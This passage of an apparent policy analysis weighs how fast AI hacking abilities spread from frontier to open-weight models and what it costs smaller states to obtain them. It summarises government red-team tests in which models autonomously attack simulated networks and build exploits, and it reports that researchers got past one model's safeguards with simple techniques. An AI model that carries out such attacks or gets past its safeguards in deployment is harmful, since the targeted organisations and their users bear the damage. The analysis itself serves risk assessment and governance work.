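| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
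| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from a post on the security site Openwall (2026), and the November ones from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The share of flaws with a fix doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of that backlog is too recent to count as neglect, and some of the reports in it describe flaws that don't exist, because Anthropic sent many without an independent check. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

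The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. He adds that neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so the public record probably understates the benefit where one company controls the software. Open-source projects are short of people. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down so that they can write fixes, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*.

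Installing the fixes takes longer still. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). But the security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a large number of new fixes could temporarily leave slow organisations worse off.

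At 1,293 firms, between 86 and 97 percent of open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Firms may usually fix flaws faster than this suggests, because neglected flaws accumulate in any count of open ones, but attackers can still use the old flaws.

Attackers haven't yet made much use of the flaws that AI finds. Cornelißen reports that, of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited by November. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. Moody's analysts think that high computing costs and restricted access to frontier models are holding back large automated campaigns, and that these barriers are probably temporary. Saxe himself estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. A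 hospital that takes three months to install a fix could use up most of that gap on installation alone.

Defence by stronger models is least convincing for harms that can't be undone, such as deaths in a pandemic. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. A better model might design a vaccine within days, but companies would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. *Small models, big threats* (2026) likewise finds that defensive AI is promising against cyberattacks and harmful digital media but may be ill-equipped for threats that favour the attacker more. For a pathogen, a safer plan is to stop the attacker in a way that doesn't depend on having the better model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

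## How long a dangerous capability stays with the leaders

Premise 2 of the marginality claim is that dangerous capabilities stay with the leading systems long enough to matter. The lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing elsewhere. In 2026 the British and American governments measured this lag for hacking, which testers can assess by giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds.

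### How a capability leaves the frontier

The effect of open-weight release is the easiest to measure, because researchers can download the model and test it themselves. The licences impose few restrictions. The Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot, another Chinese company, attaches some conditions to Kimi K3, such as requiring a separate agreement from certain businesses that sell access to it. But TechInformed reports that these conditions don't cover internal use, so an intelligence service could run Kimi K3 on its own servers without breaking the licence.

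Distillation copies only what the stronger model answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking, but it is only a guess. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* expresses doubt that distillation has helped open models much.

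Someone who stole a new model's weights would have all its capabilities at once, including any that the developer keeps from the public. The weights can fit on an ordinary hard drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Outsiders might never find out about the theft, so tests of published models don't show how soon a successful thief gets a capability.

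Someone can also rent access to a closed model, under a false name if necessary, or buy access from a middleman who holds a legitimate account. This gives them the newest publicly available model with no lag, though the developer's safeguards still apply.

### The British study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first published an estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

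The first test had 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding flaws in software or breaking cryptography. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little experience of security, and the hardest eight usually required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

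The second test used "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. AISI gives the most detail on a range called The Last Ones. The model starts inside a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

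On this long attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the leading models on this task. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits the best open-weight model of the time, but not every strong open-weight model.

Long attacks probably show a larger lag because one failure can end them. A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and can't retry will complete all 32 steps in about 19 percent of its attempts. At 90 percent per step, it will complete them in about 3 percent, so a small difference in skill on short tasks becomes a large difference on long attacks. But real models can often retry, and AISI couldn't tell whether they stalled because one step was too hard or because they lost track of a long plan. AISI also treats the ranges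 as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the lag at four to eight months. That figure came from outside data on general performance, so it doesn't show how the lag in hacking ability has changed.

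AISI thinks its study slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. The most important caveat is that GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps. AISI said it couldn't predict from this result whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

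### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in American tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, which again means a lag of four months. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

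CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to compare models that hadn't all taken the same tests. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

GLM-5.2 was still far behind the April models. It solved 39 percent of a set of difficult security puzzles, compared with 66 percent for Mythos Preview and 71 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI also found a reason to distrust developers' own comparisons. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, which no developer could have trained on.

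Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days after CAISI's report. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each one into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. The most serious kind of exploit lets the attacker run any code they like.

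| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Most serious kind of exploit, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

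Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The averages don't show this result, but it matters for premise 2, and it came about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model. At one success in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But failed attempts against a real company might alert someone, whereas The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

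### Whether open-weight models have matched those of April 2026

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, came close to matching Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* because both can build complete exploits without human help. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight rivals are dangerous.

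Other testers rated GLM-5.3 somewhat lower. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, but less of it.

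Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably did catch up, at least in attacks on small networks. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new ranges. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. So an ability that Anthropic had limited to selected partners in April was available for anyone to download about seven months later.

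The first range in Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, simulates a small company with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network with no passwords, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, so their equal results there are little evidence of equal ability. With so few attempts, the tests could also miss a moderate difference between the models.

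AISI didn't test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro builds exploits, which was Kimi K3's greatest weakness. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, up from 33 percent for Kimi K3. Moonshot says the model is still behind the best closed models.

Some of Mythos Preview's abilities may never have been exclusive to it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports on two studies suggesting that even small open-weight models can reproduce most of the analyses of software flaws that Anthropic published to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. But explaining a flaw is only one part of an attack, and Mythos could also build working exploits.

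Frontier models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, even though it has stronger security than The Last Ones and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Faisal, AISI thinks open-weight models are likely to reach the level of today's closed ones during 2027.

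### What a lag of a few months means

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the lag measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking ability | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
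| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Simulated network attacks | about 4½ months |

These estimates agree fairly well, given how different the tests are. Epoch AI found that the lag in overall ability averaged four months between January and May 2026.

Whether a few months is "long enough to matter" depends on what people need to do in that time. A typical organisation takes about three months to patch a flaw, so it has time to install a fix that already exists when the lag begins. Governments need longer. Six months after agreeing to hold a dialogue, the United States and China were still planning their alert channel. By then, anyone could download a model that probably matched the leading models of April. If premise 2 means that the leaders have time to negotiate limits before a hacking ability spreads, the evidence is against it.

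Much less is known about biology, where a lead of a few months would help even less because vaccines take so long to test and make. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with potentially harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

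The lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. AISI measures hacking ability partly by how long a task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A model that can handle tasks only half as long as the leader can would be eight months behind at the old rate, but 4.7 months behind at the new one. A defender with the best closed model may therefore be as far ahead of attackers as before, even though any particular ability reaches attackers sooner.

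### What could lengthen the lag

The measured lag is close to the shortest possible wait, because testers usually measure it just after an open-weight model comes out. Suppose a new open-weight model matches the frontier of five months ago. Capabilities the leaders achieved after that point won't spread until the next open release. If that comes six months later, some capabilities will take up to 11 months to spread, and if it comes a year later, up to 17. The waits were short in 2026 because several companies released strong open-weight models, in June, July, August and October, so a delay at one company would have made little difference.

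A new American rule could slow all the Chinese developers at once. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get around the export controls on chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule is too recent to have affected the models in the table, and it doesn't stop people from running models they have already downloaded.

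Blocking distillation may cause a shorter delay. If Anthropic's filters were the reason Kimi K3 was so poor at building exploits, they delayed Moonshot by only about three months, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better in October. Moonshot might have found other training data or trained the model for longer.

Chinese developers have also set some limits themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and had vetted security partners test it during that time. Two weeks adds little to a lag of several months. The safeguards also didn't achieve much, if Anthropic's tests are right. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques.

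Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test, a modest reduction from the 90.5 percent solved by a version trained with that material. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7 percent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro met Moonshot's standard. But the standard is weak, because if every developer follows it, one careless release allows all the others to release more dangerous models.

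### Whether only the leading states can stop the spread

A defender of the marginality claim can accept that the lag is short, giving up premise 2, and still conclude that other states deserve little effort. Every open-weight model in the table comes from a Chinese company, and Russia, Iran and North Korea only had to wait for someone to publish models with these abilities. On this view, states far from the frontier get dangerous models only because developers in the United States and China release or lose them, so governance effort should go to those two countries.

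This is a good argument for models that nobody has published yet. No open-weight model in AISI's tests has matched GPT-6 Astra, and very few companies seem likely to produce one that does in 2027. Two governments have authority over nearly all of those companies. Persuading the companies to keep such a model closed, or to wait until defenders have prepared, would protect against every group that can't build one itself, which is more than any agreement with Iran could do.

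The argument doesn't help with models already public. Moonshot can't take back Kimi K3.1 Pro, and someone with its weights could try to train the missing hacking skills back in. What happens with it now depends on the people who have copies and on how well their targets are defended. Other states partly control both, since they can prosecute criminals on their territory and protect their own hospitals.

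Theft fits the argument only in part, because a developer in a leading state decides how well to guard its weights but a government elsewhere decides whether to try to steal them. Limits on open release could even give a state more reason to steal a strong model, since it could no longer download one. The limits would then need to come with better security at the laboratories, and perhaps with threats or promises to the governments most likely to attempt a theft.

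Independent development will eventually weaken the argument too, because training a model to a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year. A mid-tier state with a large data centre and a capable developer could one day train and publish a model with dangerous capabilities without US or Chinese approval. So far there is little sign of this. The Japanese company Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra rivals Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning tests, according to SC Magazine UK. But those tests don't measure hacking, and Fugu Ultra works by coordinating several models, so it may depend on models that other companies trained.

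## What it costs a smaller state to build or run such a system

A government that wants a capable model can train one from scratch, adapt an existing one, or run an existing one as it is. Only training from scratch costs enough to come close to stopping a determined government. Training a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 takes tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, while adapting an existing model can take a few thousand dollars, and a simulated cyberattack with a finished model costs less than $100.

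### Training from scratch

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a training run gets 40 percent of that speed. Ten thousand H100s then perform

*10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁸ operations a second*

and finish the job in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

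Buying the chips would cost $260 million at $26,000 each, the 2025 price given in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Renting them for 58 days, or about 14 million chip-hours, would cost about $28 million at OpenAI's 2025 rate of roughly $2 an hour per chip. That rate is based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its supply grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A small customer would probably pay more, and rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

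Many governments could afford this, including Russia's. If the 9,000 processors that Sber reportedly obtained were all H100s, they would finish the run in about nine weeks.

But a run of this size is now far below the frontier. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the largest runs have followed that trend since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they are now about 400 times as large as GPT-4's, and the same 10,000 chips would need more than 60 years to complete one. Both figures may be too high, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute.

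The final training run is also only part of the cost. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments to work out what to train and how, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains. Even followers such as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese company, do this, although they can copy some of what the leaders have worked out.

### How long a smaller builder has to wait

A short formula turns the access effect, by which falling costs bring a capability within more developers' budgets, into a delay in years. Suppose the first developer to reach a capability spent an amount *C* on it, and the cost then falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C/gᵗ*. A builder with 1/*R* of the first developer's budget can afford it once *gᵗ = R*, which happens after

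*t = ln(R) / ln(g)* years.

If a builder has a hundredth of the budget (*R* = 100) and costs fall fourfold a year (*g* = 4), the delay is 3.3 years.

Costs probably fall faster than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about ten each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI also finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives a *g* of about 15, with a range from about 3 to 75. At 15, the delay drops from 3.3 years to 1.7.

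| Smaller builder's budget | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 15 | *g* = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a much smaller budget adds only a modest delay. With a *g* of 15, a builder with a tenth of another's money waits ten months longer. Losing access to new chips matters even less. A sanctioned state that gets no benefit from cheaper hardware would have a *g* of 10. With a hundredth of the budget, it would wait 2 years longer instead of 1.7.

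The weak point is *g*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three well-known estimates of software progress, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. With cheaper chips included, they imply a delay of roughly three years at one hundredth of the budget. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, which would cut the delay to about a year. It tracks the least training compute that any model has so far needed to reach a given level. This is close to what a follower wants to know, but the estimate is an average that uses subjectively chosen weights.

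Small builders may also gain less than average from better software. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a very small training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. A state that trains at a hundredth of the leader's scale might therefore get only part of the benefit. It would also depend on others for the best ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by University of Chicago researchers and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

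The formula leaves out the time needed to learn a new method and then train with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of a training run's length, and that time is in addition to the figures in the table.

### Switzerland, DeepSeek and Z.ai

Switzerland has already tried to build a national model. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or about 6.3×10²⁴ operations in total, a third of the estimate for GPT-4. The 10,000 H100s in the example would complete this run in 18 days, for about $9 million at OpenAI's rental rate.

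That supports the arithmetic, and a country of nine million people evidently can train a large model. But Apertus was far behind the leading models of 2025. It was also weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which came out eight months earlier and took about 4×10²⁴ operations on Epoch AI's estimate, even though the Swiss team used about 50% more compute. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Swiss team cared more about openness and covering many languages than about topping the rankings. Still, it suggests that for a mid-tier state, knowing how to train a model can matter more than having the chips.

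A skilled follower can stay closer to the frontier than its budget would suggest. One example is Z.ai, which made the GLM models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's $16 billion, so the two Chinese companies together probably spent less than $700 million. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier in overall ability, whereas the formula gives a lag of ten months for a tenth of the budget and a *g* of 15.

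One explanation is that *g* is higher for followers, as MIRI's estimate implies. Another is that total spending exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic spends much of its money on serving customers. Either way, a few hundred million dollars a year can keep a good team within a year of the frontier. France or South Korea could raise that money more easily than it could assemble such a team.

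### Adapting an existing model

A state without such a team can start from a model that someone else has published. DeepSeek did this when it trained smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba on R1's answers. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a hard science test, while the smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8 percent.

This kind of distillation can work with around 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. Training the 32-billion-weight student on that much text takes about 8×10²⁰ operations, by the same rule of six operations per weight per token. Eight rented H100s would finish in about three days for around $1,000. The teacher's answers and failed attempts add to the cost, but the total is still tiny compared with training from scratch.

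Epoch AI thinks distillation reduces the compute a follower needs for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow ability, and a government that wants a hacking tool doesn't need a model that is also good at law or poetry.

Some skills, such as reasoning through long tasks, are harder to copy. A model usually learns to reason this way by trial and error on a very large number of practice problems, and a state would have to build those problems and pay for the training. It would probably have to do the same to add hacking skills that the developer of a published model had left out.

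### Running a finished model

Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware, but a government can easily afford it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, so 35 H100 GPUs, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just about hold them. Those GPUs would cost about $900,000, and one such installation can serve many users at once. Smaller models need less hardware. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

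The price of using models has been falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest, 75-fold a year, when a model had first reached the score, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on the science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

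This is a price for running models, not for training them, so putting 13 into the delay formula would be a mistake, even though it happens to be close to the central estimate of *g*. A developer can cut its running prices by making a model smaller or serving it more efficiently, without making it cheaper for someone else to train a similar model.

For hacking, AISI worked out in its July 2026 study what the models it tested would cost at their developers' advertised prices.

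| Model | One simulated network attack (100 million tokens) | One short hacking task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The prices for short tasks are comparable because they cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The prices for network attacks are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and V4-Pro did much worse than Opus 4.5 on those attacks, so the two models' prices there aren't directly comparable. AISI's real costs may have differed because it ran the open models through other providers, and some companies may use investors' money to sell below cost.

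Twenty-two attempts on each of a thousand companies would cost about $1 million at GLM-5.2's price, a trivial sum for a state, although a model that could finish the attacks might cost more to run. In a later test on real software, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

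### Why the best results are still expensive

The newest abilities can still be expensive, even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are getting bigger and reason for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a hypothetical example of how the two trends fit together. A certain programming job might cost $50,000 with the first AI system able to do it. If costs then fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

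*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower fall. Across more than 21,000 posted prices, the quality-adjusted price of AI services only about halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer models use more tokens per task. These figures depend on the choice of tests, and they change considerably when tests whose answers may have leaked into training data are removed.

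Roodman and Bye's measure is probably the better guide to misuse, because an attacker with a fixed task can choose the cheapest model that can do it, while Zhu's measure tracks the whole market. Zhu's result matters more for a government that always wants the strongest model and puts no limit on how long it reasons.

AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate how well a model hacks (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The same model may therefore be more dangerous if its owner has more money to spend on using it.

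Hardware also limits how many copies of a model a state can run. At the end of 2025, a state with 10,000 H100s would have had about 1/170 of OpenAI's compute, so it could have run about 1/170 as many copies of the same model. The gap is probably several times larger by now, since OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

A state can make up some of this difference by using a model that needs less compute. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how much work the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could do if they ran AI agents nonstop. The agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers if they used today's most capable models, or 8 billion if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same chips can therefore run 11 to 57 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would cut a 170-fold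 disadvantage in the number of agents to between 3- and 15-fold. But each copy would be less capable, and the leader could run the same model too.

States with old chips can run fewer AI agents than the raw speed of those chips suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw speed of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. Much of the improvement comes from faster memory and better connections between chips, which Russia's ageing A100s don't have. Renting compute is difficult too. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so a small customer has to compete with companies that can pay more.

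How many copies of the system a state needs depends on the purpose. One copy is enough to answer a novice's questions about a pathogen, and a few dozen could attack a single power company. Automated AI research, or a campaign against thousands of well-defended networks at once, could use all the copies a state can run.

A shortage of skilled people may be the tightest limit. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Two hundred people at DeepSeek's rates would cost at most $40 million a year, which a government could afford. Experienced researchers would still be hard to attract, because the leading companies pay more and offer far more compute. However, a small team can sometimes do a lot, as when academics came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its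 release. That is one reason to expect small states to acquire specialised biological tools before they have general-purpose models of their own.

### What a mid-tier state can reach, and when

A mid-tier state can already run any model whose weights are published, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can take over a small simulated company network without human help. Running such a model takes a few dozen good chips, so Russia can do it, and Iran and North Korea probably can too.

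The formula gives a rough estimate of which models a smaller state could afford to train itself. If *g* is 15, a state with a hundredth of the leaders' budget could afford in November 2026 to train models like those the leaders first trained in spring 2025. With a tenth of their budget, it could train models like those from early 2026. It could afford to match the leaders' best November 2026 models only later.

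| Route to a model as good as the best of November 2026 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Train one with a tenth of the leaders' budget | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2027 to end of 2028 |
| Train one with a hundredth of the budget | Summer 2028 | End of 2027 to early 2031 |

The state could afford a training run by these dates, but a team without much experience would need longer. Downloading an open-weight model will probably be quicker. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, they will match the best closed models of November 2026 by mid-2027, probably a few months before the better-funded state could begin its training run. But AISI says it is uncertain whether that lag will change. The state's own programme would matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

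A large data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If the compute used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be almost 30 times as great by the time a site begun today opens. Building such a site is therefore a poor way to catch up with the leaders, but it makes older capabilities easy to reproduce. The site planned in France for Mistral, with the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, could repeat GPT-4's training in about 11 hours.

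They would also remove much of the limit on how many copies of a model a state could run. The owners of the Abu Dhabi campus plan to finish it by 2030. If they do, it could run about 12 times as many copies of a given model as all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, although the Emirati government would have to share the campus with American companies.

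## What still separates having a capable model from causing mass harm

Almost any government can now afford to run a model that can take over a small simulated company network without human help. Premise 3 of the marginality claim is that states that obtain such an ability lack either the other means or the will to use it. Whether a state has the means depends on the kind of attack. Stealing customer records requires little besides the model, but starting an epidemic also requires a laboratory and people who can work in it.

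### Uplift and bottlenecks

Researchers call what AI adds to a person's existing abilities "uplift". *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) compares people who have a model with people who have only other technologies, such as a search engine. By that comparison, a model that repeats what is in every textbook gives almost no uplift. A bottleneck is whatever an attacker still lacks after getting help from AI. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, mentions the materials for a biological weapon as a possible example.

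Suppose a biological attack has three stages, and the attacker has to succeed at each one before starting the next. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the chance of success at each stage, multiplied together.

| Attacker | Planning | Laboratory work | Delivery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 20% | 1% | 25% | 0.05% |
| Novices with AI | 80% | 1% | 25% | 0.2% |
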